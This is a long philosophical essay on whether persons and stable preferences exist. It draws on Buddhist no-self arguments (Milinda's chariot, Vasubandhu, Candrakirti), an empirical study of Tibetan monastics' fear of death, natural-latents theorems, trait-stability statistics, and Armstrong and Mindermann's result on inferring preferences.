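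Being glad of the change afterward isn't good evidence that it was an improvement either. Most people who write about awakening recommend it, but Byrnes points out that if someone brainwashed him into caring only about paper clips, he would be delighted with that too, because he would be judging the change by his new preferences.

### Testing what people choose

Choices would be better evidence. Martin's interviewees stayed in demanding jobs, which at least takes time and effort, but he didn't compare their choices with their earlier ones. Pons and colleagues didn't ask people to make any choices, but they could invite the same people back to do the tests that K.C. did, with real money, and see whether those who report a permanent change are unusually patient or inconsistent.

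The theories also make different predictions about depersonalization. Suppose researchers ask people with depersonalization to rank desserts that a waiter will bring them without any effort on their part, and then let them earn a dessert by pressing a button many times. If these people doubt only that their actions work, as Deane and colleagues suggest, they should rank the desserts much as they used to but soon give up on the button. If their feelings have stopped mattering to them, as Gerrans suggests, they should also care less about which dessert the waiter brings.

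Researchers can decide when a psychedelic experience starts, so they could give the same person both tests before, during and after a dose. They would also need to check the person's concentration with some simple sums, because someone who can't concentrate may stop pressing a button for reasons unrelated to the self.

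## King Milinda's chariot and the Buddhist arguments

Many Buddhist traditions regard losing the sense of self as an insight, and Buddhist philosophers have defended this view for some two thousand years. Their best-known argument appears in a dialogue between King Milinda and a monk called Nagasena. Researchers identify Milinda with Menander I, a Greek who ruled from a city in the Punjab around 150 BC. Nobody knows whether Nagasena was a historical person. In the dialogue, the king begins to wonder whether the monk he is speaking to exists.

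### Axle, wheels and pole

Titlin (2021) translates the exchange from Pali, an ancient Indian language, in *Discussion on the Self in "Milindapañha" on Chariot*. Milinda asks the monk his name. The monk replies that people call him Nagasena, but that this is only a name, and there is no person to be found here. The king appeals to the audience of 500 Greeks and 80,000 monks. If there is no person, he asks, who wears the robes and eats the food that people give to monks? Who keeps or breaks the moral rules? He adds that if there is no person, killing Nagasena wouldn't be wrong.

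The king then asks what the name refers to, and whether Nagasena is the hair on his head, his teeth, his liver, his tears, his brain, his feelings or his consciousness. The monk says no each time. He also denies that he is all of these together, or something besides them. The king concludes that "Nagasena" is just a sound and that the monk has told a lie.

Nagasena asks how the king got there, and the king says he came in a chariot. Nagasena then asks whether the chariot is the axle, the wheels, the pole or the yoke, or all of them together. The king says no each time, so Nagasena accuses him of lying as well, since there is evidently no chariot. The king protests that he told the truth, and that people use the name "chariot" because of the pole, the axle, the wheels and so on. Nagasena agrees, and says that people use the name "Nagasena" in the same way, because of the hair, the brain, the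 feelings and so on, but that in the highest sense there is no person.

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If "Nagasena" stands for a person who exists in his own right, that person is one of the parts of his body and mind, all of the parts together, or something besides them.
2. He is not any one of the parts.
3. He is not all of the parts together.
4. He is not something besides the parts.
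5. So "Nagasena" does not stand for a person who exists in his own right. It is a name that people use because of the parts.

This conclusion is milder than the king's first reaction suggests. Nagasena stops denying that there is a chariot once the king explains how people use the word, and he still answers to his own name.

One objection to premise 3 is that a pile of wheels and planks seems to become a chariot when a carpenter puts them together properly. The king and the monk don't discuss this, but Titlin thinks the dialogue allows for it, because the Pali word for the gathered parts suggests a working whole. Candrakirti, a Buddhist philosopher who wrote several centuries later, argued that assembly makes no difference, since each part keeps its shape. But assembly does change how the parts are related. For example, a wheel carries weight once it is on an axle. If a person is a set of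 parts that work together, premise 3 is false, though that wouldn't mean that people have an inner self.

Only premise 4 rules out an inner self, and the dialogue gives no reason to accept that premise. A Hindu who believed in a soul would have answered yes when the king asked whether Nagasena was something besides his parts.

### The five aggregates

Earlier Buddhist texts contain arguments that do give reasons. They start from a list of what a person consists of, the five aggregates:

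- Form: the body and other matter.
- Feeling: the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience.
- Perception: recognizing things and putting labels on them.
- Volitional formations: intentions, habits and other forces that lead to action.
- Consciousness: being aware of something.

When Joe takes the cake, his hand is form, his pleasure at the smell is feeling, and his recognition of the cake is perception. His intention to take it is a volitional formation, and his awareness of all this is consciousness. His preference for cake would belong partly with his feelings and partly with his habits.

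According to tradition, the Buddha used this list in his second discourse, titled *The Five (Brethren)* in one translation, which he gave to his first five disciples. He first argues that the body is not the self because nobody can fully control it. If the body were the self, it wouldn't get sick, and a person could say "let my body be like this" and it would be so. He then makes the same argument about the other four aggregates.

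His second argument is from impermanence. In Dhamma.gift's *The Characteristic of Nonself*, another translation, he asks the disciples whether form is permanent, and they say it isn't. He asks whether something impermanent is happiness or suffering, and they say suffering. He then asks whether it is right to think of such a thing as "this is my self", and they say no. He repeats the questions for the rest of the list.

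Ilieva (2017), in *Review of and Response to Mark Siderits's Interpretation of Not-Self*, sets out how the philosopher Mark Siderits reconstructs these arguments. Both need a premise that the Buddha doesn't state, that a person is nothing more than the five aggregates. Without it, they show only that none of the five is the self. In Siderits's version, the argument from impermanence also assumes that a self would have to last forever. That assumption was fair against opponents who believed in an eternal soul. But most people would be satisfied with a self that lasted from childhood to old age, and a preference can be stable without lasting forever.

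### "Let my feeling be thus"

The argument from lack of control has more to do with preferences. If Joe contains a self that has preferences, we would expect it to control at least Joe's own mind. Yet he can't make fruit taste like cake by wanting it to, or stop craving cake just by deciding to.

However, it isn't obvious that a self would need so much control, since a driver whose car skids is still the driver. In *The ātman and its negation*, Wynne (2011) finds it hard to see why being able to control the aggregates would make them one's self. He also notes that the argument addresses only the idea that the aggregates are the self, not the idea that a separate self controls them from within. Apart from the texts that record this sermon, only one Pali discourse contains the argument.

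Siderits offers a version of the argument that addresses the driver. Suppose the self is the part of a person that evaluates the other parts and tries to change the ones it dislikes, and that it can't do this to itself. People sometimes dislike and try to change their bodies, feelings, perceptions, intentions and states of consciousness, so none of these can be the self.

This rules out a permanent controller among the aggregates, but different parts of a person might take turns, as when Joe resists the cake one day and the fruit the next. Each wish is in control one day and criticized the other, so Joe can control himself without containing a permanent controller. However, the argument doesn't show that the wish in charge has to keep changing, so the same one could stay in charge for forty years.

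### Whether the Buddha denied the self

Several scholars doubt that the Buddha meant to deny the self. Wynne finds perhaps only one Pali discourse that explicitly denies it. In it, a nun called Vajira tells the tempter Mara that "being" is a name for a collection of aggregates, as "chariot" is for a collection of parts. Nagasena quotes her to the king. Ilieva cites a discourse in which the Buddha lists views that keep people suffering, including both "self exists for me" and "no self exists for me". She compares him to a parent who reasons with a child about a hot iron to keep the child from touching it, not to offer a theory of heat.

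In *Was The Buddha a Reductionist About The Self?*, Donegan (2020) recounts that the Buddha refused to answer when a man called Vacchagotta asked him whether there was no self. The American monk Thanissaro Bhikkhu concludes that "not-self" is a technique for letting go of things, but Donegan thinks it is also a philosophical position. Donegan says the Buddha refused to say whether the soul is the same as the body because the question presupposes that there is a soul.

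This explains some of the Buddha's silences well, but Vacchagotta's question made no such presupposition. If the Buddha's answer was that there is no self, he could have said so. His view therefore remains uncertain. The views of later Buddhist philosophers are much clearer, because they argued the matter at length with Hindus and with each other.

### Two kinds of truth

Vasubandhu, who lived in the fourth or fifth century AD, gave a more exact account of what it means to exist "in the highest sense". According to *Vasubandhu on the First Person* (2023), he asked whether the idea of a thing survives when one takes the thing apart, physically or in thought. A pot is no longer a pot once you smash it, and nothing is left to think of as water once you mentally remove its color, wetness and other qualities. Pots and water therefore exist only conventionally, while whatever passes both tests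 exists ultimately. For Vasubandhu, the things that pass are momentary events, such as an occurrence of heat or of pleasure, which help to cause other such events.

A person is a stream of such events, so persons exist conventionally, but claims about things that exist conventionally can still be true. "There's a pot" is true because talking about pots is useful and indirectly reflects the ultimate events. "Joe prefers cake" could be true in the same way, if events in the stream called Joe regularly lead to choices of cake. Dennett defends centers of gravity on similar grounds.

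Chadha and Nichols (2026), in *Questioning the grounds for Buddhist Physicalism*, think that Siderits overemphasizes the two truths. They point out that Vasubandhu, in arguing against the self, mainly asks whether it causes anything. A thing with parts can be real if it has effects, but the self has none because the aggregates already explain everything a person does. A preference could pass this test more easily than the self that is supposed to hold it, since Joe's wanting the cake seems to help move his hand.

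Chadha and Nichols also doubt that Buddhists should keep the idea of a person, even as a convention. They think someone who still sees herself as a lasting person, even only by convention, will probably also keep the pride, jealousy and attachment that Buddhists want to end. They concede that the idea can be useful. For example, a student may need to think about her future self before she will study.

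### What "I" refers to

Vasubandhu, who denies that there is an inner self, holds that "I" refers to the stream of aggregates. *Vasubandhu on the First Person* traces this view to a general theory of reference, in which a word refers to whatever normally prompts competent speakers to use it. People say "milk" when they notice a certain color, taste and smell, so the word refers to those qualities together. They say "I" when they notice their own bodies, as in "I am thin", or their own mental states, as in "I am in pain", so "I" refers to these aggregates.

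On this theory, people can refer to something while being badly wrong about what it is, as they did when they thought whales were fish. Joe may believe that "I" refers to an unchanging owner of his experiences, but when he says "I'm hungry", he says something true about the stream. Vasubandhu compares such statements to "the forest has borne fruit", which is true if some of the trees have.

A Hindu opponent objects that the theory can't explain why Joe's "I" never refers to somebody else's body, even though he can see other bodies too. Vasubandhu replies that each use of "I" comes from a habit left by earlier uses in the same stream, and that this habit is directed only at that stream. He thinks people bring the habit from past lives, but the reply would work just as well if they were born with it or picked it up in infancy.

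The same opponent asks why anyone would act for the sake of the future if there were no self. A woman takes an umbrella because she doesn't want to get wet later, which seems to require that the woman who takes it is the same woman who stays dry. Vasubandhu replies that the thought "I would be happy" is enough to motivate her, and that "I" still refers to the aggregates. But he also believes that people care specially about their own futures because they mistake the stream for a single lasting self. He says that people who overcome this mistake care less about themselves and more about others, so he expects their preferences to change.

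### Buddhists who kept the person

The Personalists, an early group of Buddhist schools, thought this denial of the self went too far. They held that a person depends on the aggregates but is neither identical to them nor separate from them, and that the exact relation is inexplicable. Titlin describes a debate in which other Buddhists ask the Personalists whether the person is therefore one of the basic elements of reality. The Personalists say no, because a yes would have put them outside Buddhism.

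Vasubandhu answers the Personalists with his account of milk. If people say "person" because they have noticed a body, some feelings and so on, the word refers to those things, and its relation to them is not inexplicable. This answer is too quick, because a Personalist could reply that people notice how the aggregates work together, and that "person" refers to something with powers that no list of aggregates would explain. The real disagreement is over whether such powers exist. Chadha and Nichols say that Vasubandhu's main argument against the Personalists was that the person causes nothing, and on that point he seems to have the stronger case. To answer him, the Personalists would need to name something that a person does but the aggregates, working together, do not.

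Modern readers disagree about whether persons exist on Vasubandhu's view. *Vasubandhu on the First Person* argues that he reduced persons to streams of aggregates, so that they still exist, just as a forest exists even though it is only a lot of trees. Titlin thinks he went further and eliminated the self altogether. His evidence is a story in which a king asks Nagasena whether the living being is the same as the body or different. Nagasena refuses to say, and asks the king whether the mangoes on the tree in his palace are sweet or sour. The king says there is no such tree. Nagasena replies that there is no living being either, so nobody can say how it is related to the body.

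The story is weak evidence for Titlin's reading. The king's word for "living being" can also mean a soul, and Vasubandhu could deny that there are souls while agreeing that the king is a person. Elsewhere, Vasubandhu says he does not object to people using "self" as a figure of speech for the aggregates.

### Wanting the same thing again

The philosophers of the Nyaya school, a Hindu school that specialized in logic, thought that no stream of separate events could explain desire. The school's founding text lists desire first among the signs of a self, and an early commentator, Vatsyayana, explains why it is a sign. A man who once enjoyed something later sees another thing of the same kind and wants it because he remembers the earlier pleasure. To want it, he must connect that pleasure with what he sees now. One person's pleasure doesn't give another person a memory of having enjoyed something.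 If the man were only a series of separate events, his seeing the second thing would be as unconnected to the earlier pleasure as another person's seeing it would be. Vatsyayana concludes that the same subject must have had the pleasure and now have the desire.

If this argument is sound, preferences require a self, because most preferences depend on what somebody has enjoyed before. Joe's taste for cake, for example, would prove that he has a self.

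Vasubandhu replied to the school's similar arguments about memory and action, and his replies also apply to desire. When Joe eats a good cake on Monday, the experience leaves a trace. The trace lasts only a moment, but it produces another like it, and so on down the stream. On Tuesday, the sight of the counter turns the latest trace into a memory of Monday's cake. In Vasubandhu's account, quoted by Chadha and Nichols, recollection then leads to interest, interest to consideration, consideration to an effort of will, and the effort to a surge of energy that moves the body. He asks, "So, what does the self do here?", implying that it does nothing.

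The Nyaya philosophers noticed that one person's experiences can also cause another's. Suppose a man tells his friend about blowing out the candles on his fifth birthday, and years later the friend seems to remember doing it himself. The friend's experience resembles the original and was caused by it, but it isn't a real memory, because the event happened to someone else. The Nyaya school can say that a different self blew out the candles. Vasubandhu has to say that only some causal connections make a memory one's own. He compares this to owning a cow, which in his view means causing certain changes in the cow. He doesn't specify the right connections in detail, but someone easily could. They could require the causal chain to stay within one body, which would rule out the friend's false memory because it reached him through a conversation.

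Vasubandhu's reply is even stronger for desire than for memory. If a colleague tells Joe how good the cake was, he may want some, although she was the one who enjoyed it. Information about a past pleasure, however it arrives, is enough to produce a desire. A bakery may order the same flour every spring because of a note left by a baker who has since retired, even if nobody now working there has tasted the bread.

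A Nyaya philosopher could answer that wanting something again is different, since it includes the thought "this pleased me before". But that thought is another event for Vasubandhu to explain, and it can be false, like the friend's memory of the candles. So Vatsyayana's argument does not show that desire requires a lasting inner subject.

It does draw attention to the fact that two options have to come together somewhere before they can be ranked. If one man wants cake and another wants fruit, it doesn't follow that anybody prefers one to the other. Vasubandhu can say that the options come together in a single mental event, the "consideration" in his chain. That explains how Joe can rank cake above fruit at noon, but it doesn't guarantee that he will still do so at three, because the ranking may last in the stream for decades or disappear within hours.

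The Nyaya view of the self doesn't guarantee stable preferences either, since the school held that desires are qualities of the self that come and go while the self stays the same.

### The elephant and the snake

Candrakirti accepted that there is no permanent self, but he thought that proving it does people little good. He imagines a man who finds a snake in a hole in his house and calms himself by checking that the hole contains no elephant. The elephant stands for the permanent self of the philosophers, and the snake stands for the ordinary habit of thinking "I" and "mine". Candrakirti points out that animals have this habit too without holding any theory of a permanent self, so refuting the theory does not remove the habit.

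Candrakirti also rejected Vasubandhu's claim that "I" refers to the aggregates. He considered seven possible relations between a chariot and its parts, including sameness and difference, and argued that none of them worked. He drew the same conclusion about persons. But he saw no reason for people to stop talking about chariots or persons, since both terms work in everyday speech as long as nobody analyzes them. The analysis was meant to weaken the habit of believing in a self, and he expected it to do so only as part of meditation.

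Wynne recounts a much older text in which a monk called Khemaka tells his elders that he can find no self in any of the five aggregates, yet still has the feeling "I am". He recommends repeatedly watching the aggregates arise and pass away until the feeling goes too.

### Monks and the fear of death

Buddhist philosophers have long taught that people fear death because they believe in a lasting self, and that giving up this belief should make them less afraid and more generous. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) tested this by comparing Tibetan Buddhist monastics living in India with lay Tibetans, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Christian or nonreligious Americans.

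They first asked 520 people how similar they would be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, including in personality, likes and dislikes, and values. People answered on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that they had a core self that stays the same. In a larger sample of 1,585 people, the researchers measured fear of "self-annihilation" by having people rate statements, also from 1 to 7. One such statement was that dying in a year would be frightening because it would destroy the self.

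Finally, 1,181 people imagined that they had six months to live and one dose of a medicine that would give them six more. They could keep it or give it to a stranger with the same illness. They made this choice ten times, as the stranger's potential gain rose from a month or less to more than five years. Lay Tibetans and Bhutanese didn't take part in this test.

| Group | Similarity to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Always kept the medicine |
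| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | – |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | – |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (not religious) | 26% (Christian), 31% (not religious) |

The monastics rejected the self more firmly than anyone else, and all of them answered 0 for five years ahead. Yet they were by far the most afraid of losing the self, and most wouldn't give up six months of life even if a stranger would gain more than five years. Nichols and colleagues had predicted the opposite. In a way, 30 Tibetan Buddhist scholars had too, since they said that a good Buddhist's fear should average 2.23.

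The monastics also said the doctrine comforted them. On a checklist of reasons not to fear death, 95 percent of them ticked the statement that no self stays the same over time. But 67 percent of the Hindus ticked it too, although Hindus on average believed in an unchanging core self. Ticking the statement may therefore be weak evidence of what people believe.

Nichols and colleagues considered other explanations. Weaker belief in an afterlife doesn't seem to explain the results, since the monastics believed in one at least as much as the other religious groups did. The researchers couldn't rule out that the monastics were more honest about keeping the medicine, or that they thought a monk's life does more good than a stranger's. The fear questionnaire may also have confused people, because 1 meant "totally correct" on it but "strongly disagree" on the questions about a core self. Anyone unafraid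 who mixed up the two scales would have appeared very afraid. Such a mix-up can't explain the choices about the medicine, though, and only the monastics' fear of self-annihilation stood out, while their overall fear of death was similar to that of most other groups.

The researchers' own explanation is close to Candrakirti's. Tibetan philosophers distinguish between a belief in the self learned from doctrine, which argument can remove, and an innate belief, which only long meditation can reach. None of the monastics in the study was a long-term meditator. Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics still felt that they themselves had lived through the events they remembered, and that philosophy does not remove this feeling. They may also have stopped believing that the self goes on into another life. Death would then threaten the only self they still felt they had, whereas Christians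 and Hindus expect theirs to survive.

This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure whether the monastics felt they were the people in their memories. The monastics also differed from the other groups in much besides doctrine, including how they lived. The lay Tibetans would have made the best comparison, but they weren't offered the medicine. The results are strong evidence against the idea that people who sincerely deny the self will fear death less or care less about their own survival. They don't count against Vasubandhu's claim about people who have fully overcome the illusion, since he thought this takes meditation as well as argument.

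The monastics still had preferences even though they denied the self. They expected to have entirely different likes, values and goals in five years, but nearly three-quarters of them made the same choice about the medicine all ten times. The researchers had to leave out 73 of the 701 Americans for giving the medicine away when the stranger would gain a little time but keeping it when the stranger would gain more.

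## Is a person a variable that any good model would find?

Nearly three-quarters of the Tibetan monastics kept the medicine all ten times, so anyone who had watched their first few choices could usually have predicted the rest. A Buddhist philosopher could accept this and still call "monk" only a convenient name for a stream of events. If the name is only a convenience, perhaps an alien or an AI could predict the same choices without any concept of a monk. That depends on when two accurate models of the same data must contain the same hidden variables.

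In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove two theorems about this question, hoping to learn when humans and AI systems can be sure of translating each other's concepts.

### Alice's variable and Bob's

Alice and Bob each have a generative model of the same data, which come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. Their models make identical predictions but may use different latent variables. Alice wants to know whether she could work out the value of her variable from Bob's, whichever variable he uses.

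The answer depends on two conditions. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the positions and speeds of the molecules in two well-separated portions of a gas, and Λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the temperature. One condition is mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Once you know the temperature, the molecules in one portion tell you nothing more about those in the other. The other condition is redundancy:

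Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are rules for calculating Λ, so you can work out the temperature from either portion alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so the errors are measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin before you flip it. The error in redundancy is the uncertainty about Λ that remains once you know X₁, written H(Λ | X₁), or the same quantity for X₂. The error in mediation is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once you know Λ.

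According to the first theorem, if one variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another variable Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′. With errors of ε_med and ε_red, the theorem becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Intuitively, Λ accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Λ′ can be worked out from either part alone, so it is something they have in common, and Λ must account for it too. More exactly, when Λ is held at one value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent. But both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself and can't vary. Each value of Λ therefore has only one value of Λ′.

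The second theorem answers Alice's question. Suppose she and Bob agree on the probabilities of the data, and each has a variable that mediates. Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" follows from the first theorem. The "only if" holds because Bob could choose X₁ itself, a complete record of every molecule in the first portion, as his variable. This mediates, since someone who already knows X₁ can't learn any more from it. He could equally choose X₂. Alice can recover her variable in both cases only if it is redundant.

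If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, the two latents determine each other. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett allowed that two observers might find different patterns in the same behavior, with no further fact about who was right. If the pattern is a natural latent, they would have to agree on it, although they might describe it differently.

### Two thousand coin flips

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

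The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because once it is known, the flips in one batch give no further information about the flips in the other. The majority result is almost redundant, because the two batches will nearly always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. After seeing one batch, Carol has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the majority in the other. The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority.

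A rough check gives a similar error. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the majority is in doubt only if the bias lies in a band about 0.06 wide around one half. The uncertainty in that band is about 1 bit, which gives an error of about 0.06 × 1 = 0.06 bits.

### Joe's lunches as coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their theorems to a person, but one can try applying them to Joe. Suppose the cafeteria staff toss a coin every day to decide whether the cake or the fruit goes at the front. Joe's disposition, his long-run probability of taking the cake, corresponds to the bias of Carol's coin. His lunches in January and in June are the two batches. "Joe usually takes the cake" corresponds to a majority of heads.

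Joe eats only about 20 lunches at work in a month. The same calculation with 20 flips per batch gives an error of about 0.37 bits, and the theorem's limit rises to 0.74 bits. This limit guarantees very little, since the answer to a yes-or-no question can't contain more than 1 bit. With 250 lunches per batch, about a year's worth, the error would fall to roughly 0.12 bits.

These numbers depend on treating every disposition as equally likely. If everyone took the cake either 90 or 10 percent of the time, a month of lunches would almost always show which kind of person Joe was. If the figures were 55 and 45 percent, a month would show very little. So two observers should soon agree about Joe's strong preferences but may never agree about his weak ones. Similarly, people in the choice-blindness experiments were more likely to notice a swap when they had been confident of their choice.

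### The person-situation debate

Psychologists argued for decades about whether people behave consistently enough to have lasting traits. *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* recounts that researchers in the 1960s did not find substantial correlations between personality traits and what people did at a given moment. Walter Mischel concluded that there was no good evidence for stable traits. Seymour Epstein replied that traits could exist even if situations strongly influenced behavior, and that researchers would find them if they looked at more than one occasion.

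A single occasion is poor evidence of what a person is usually like. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites research on how outgoing, anxious or conscientious people are from moment to moment. Lasting differences between people accounted for only 18 to 33 percent of the variation, and the rest came from the same people behaving differently at different times. We would therefore expect people's behavior on one occasion to correlate with their behavior on another at only 0.18 to 0.33.

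Suppose the correlation is 0.2, so that lasting differences contribute 0.2 of the variance and the particular occasion contributes 0.8. If you average a person's behavior over k occasions, the lasting part stays the same, but the chance influences tend to cancel out and their variance shrinks to 0.8/k. The correlation between two such averages is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/k)

This is a case of the Spearman-Brown formula, usually written kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between single occasions and k is the number of occasions averaged. Averages of 10 occasions have a correlation of 0.71, and averages of 50 have a correlation of 0.93. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational*, note that Epstein found such increases in several areas of behavior.

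W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, argues that this is more than a statistical trick. People who call someone friendly usually mean that she will be friendly over the long run, which is what matters when choosing a roommate or an employee. This seems right, but Mischel still has a point about single occasions. One previous lunch is weak evidence of whether Joe will take the cake today, and even perfect knowledge of his habits would leave most of the variation unexplained.

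A high correlation shows only that people keep their relative positions. If everyone's liking for cake halved between January and June, the correlation would be the same. *How Stable, Really?* reports that traits are moderately consistent over long periods and become more consistent with age, while behavior varies a lot in the short term.

### Where Joe differs from a coin

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that the lasting disposition is the only thing different occasions have in common. Mediation requires much the same of Joe's two batches of lunches. Coin flips meet this requirement, but a person's choices on different occasions often have other things in common.

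Moods are one reason. If Joe is miserable from late January to early February and eats cake for comfort, his last lunches in January will help predict his first ones in February, even for someone who knows his usual tastes. Comparing January with June mostly avoids this problem. Wentworth and Lorell similarly choose portions of gas that aren't too close together.

A mood that lasts for just one of the two months causes a different problem. It leaves mediation between the months intact but makes it harder to work out Joe's disposition from either month alone. Suppose lasting differences contribute 0.2 of the variance, the mood of the month 0.1 and the particular day 0.7. The correlation between two monthly averages of 50 occasions is then

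0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.7/50) = 0.64

This is well below 0.93, and no number of extra observations within those two months could raise it above 0.67.

Roles are harder to deal with because they can last for years. A nurse may be patient at work in both January and June because her job demands it, but short-tempered at home. A model that gives her a single level of patience will miss the connection between her two months at work. It could instead include a rule, such as "patient at work, impatient at home", but each batch of data would then have to cover both places, because data from work alone wouldn't be enough to learn the whole rule.

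Unlike coins, people also remember what they have said. If Joe tells his colleague in January that he prefers fruit, he may eat more fruit in June to live up to it, just as people in the choice-blindness experiments went on leaning toward answers they had never given. In that case, his original taste no longer explains the whole link between January and June, because the remark itself affected what he ate.

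### A story can be a hidden cause

A better model would add a variable for what Joe now believes about himself. Together with his taste, this belief might account for everything January and June have in common. If it affects both what he says and what he eats, an observer can work it out from either.

So the self could be a story and also a variable that a good model has to contain. If Dennett's robot acts on what it prints, as in Velleman's version, anyone predicting where it will go needs to know the story, even if Gilbert is fictional. But a story that only described the robot's movements would match them too, so the match doesn't prove that the story influences them.

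A model can more easily leave out a person's story about herself if the story doesn't influence her behavior. K.R., the woman with Alzheimer's disease, kept her old view of herself after her personality had changed. A model needs that view to predict what she will say about herself, but may not need it to predict how she will behave.

### The person and the preferences

Much of what makes Joe recognizable is easier to find than his taste in desserts. His face, voice, height, native language and way of walking stay much the same from January to June. These features are close to redundant, because a few seconds of video from either month would be enough to pick him out from his colleagues. They also explain a lot of what the two months have in common, so treating the January man and the June man as the same person should help a model predict what will happen in the cafeteria.

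This supports the existence of Joe, the man with the tray, which hardly anyone doubted. It doesn't show that he contains an owner of experiences, since we can model the video without one. It also doesn't show that his preferences are unified. For example, the stamp collector who makes the same three losing swaps every Saturday has circular preferences. You can discover the circle from any one Saturday, and once you know it, you learn nothing more about one Saturday from another. The circle is therefore a perfect natural latent, but it contains no ranking of the stamps.

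### Three explanations of the same lunch

Even a complete record of what someone does may not be enough to determine their goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a goal and a planner. The goal scores every action in every situation. The planner, which contains all of the person's reasoning ability and biases, turns the goal into behavior.

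Suppose Joe always takes whatever is at the front of the counter. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof yields three explanations:

1. Joe has no goals, and his planner takes whatever is at the front regardless.
2. Joe's only goal is to take whatever is at the front, and his planner chooses the best action for that goal.
3. Joe's only goal is to avoid taking whatever is at the front, and his planner always chooses the worst action for that goal.

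All three explanations fit every lunch he has ever eaten or will eat, so watching him for longer won't show which is right. A more sensible explanation, such as "Joe likes cake but is easily distracted," has the same problem, because an account in which he hates cake and his planner reverses everything he wants fits his behavior equally well.

This matters to anyone who wants to help Joe and not just predict him. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, there is some possible goal for which that action is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

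Scientists normally choose the simplest theory that fits the evidence, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether simplicity could identify the right explanation of Joe's behavior. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its goal and planner. A program that already produces Joe's behavior needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three explanations. Reversing both a goal and a planner also takes only a few lines, so simplicity gives no real reason to think that Joe likes cake rather than hates it.

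They also argue that any sensible account is more complicated than the three silly ones, because it has to describe people's biases exactly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify the size of this effect for each product and each person.

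One reply is that a similar argument would undermine physics. Someone could replace the laws of nature with a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens, but physicists reject this because they expect the real laws to produce the same events from a much shorter description. A sensible account of Joe may likewise be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce his behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal reasons for thinking otherwise, and they call this part of their argument a conjecture. The reply therefore counts somewhat against the three silly explanations, but less against the opposite of the sensible one, which is hardly longer than the sensible one itself.

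The theorem is only about behavior, so another reply is to look inside Joe's head. A neuroscientist might find a process that predicts pleasure from cake and starts his hand moving, and no process that reverses his wishes. That would be a good reason to believe he likes cake. But she would still have to decide whether his attraction to whatever is at the front is one of his goals or a flaw in his planner.

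Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people already largely agree about what others want. They must therefore share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, perhaps that people usually try to get what they like. Researchers could build such assumptions into an AI. But asking Joe to supply them is risky, because even the order of survey questions can change how people judge their own values.

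None of this contradicts the theorems about natural latents. Suppose Alice's model contains the variable "how much Joe likes cake", and Bob's contains "how much Joe hates cake", together with a planner that reverses it. Changing the sign turns one variable into the other, so each determines the other, as the theorems require. Alice and Bob have the same information about Joe but opposite opinions about what he wants. *The Plan* (2025), an update on Wentworth's research, acknowledges that natural latents explain much more about which information matters than about how to represent it. A language model could therefore predict a person's choices very accurately without settling what the person wants.

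### The rational agent inside the shell

Economists who try to correct people's mistakes have to decide what counts as a mistake. Infante and colleagues criticize those who picture a person as a flawless reasoner inside a psychological shell. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, these economists attribute every inconsistency to the planner.

Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen that shows how hard this is to justify. Workers chose a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, to receive a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose just after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. Hunger at the moment of choosing seems irrelevant to what someone should eat next week, but this doesn't show whether choosing the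 apple or the Mars bar is the mistake.

Some economists might identify the inner reasoner with what psychologists call System 2, which is slow, deliberate thinking, as opposed to the fast, automatic System 1. Infante and colleagues doubt that this works. System 1 evolved earlier, and deliberate thinking may have developed to help it with difficult problems. If so, System 2 needn't have a complete set of preferences of its own. They also cite Daniel Kahneman's point that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do, whereas these economists explain only the mistakes.

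In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) thinks defenders of corrected preferences don't need the inner reasoner, because they can say that the corrected preferences are the ones a person ought to have, given her actual desires. Thoma objects that these desires may not determine a single ranking. Requiring a person's preferences to be consistent doesn't determine which consistent preferences she should have, just as requiring everyone to drive on the same side of the road doesn't determine which side.

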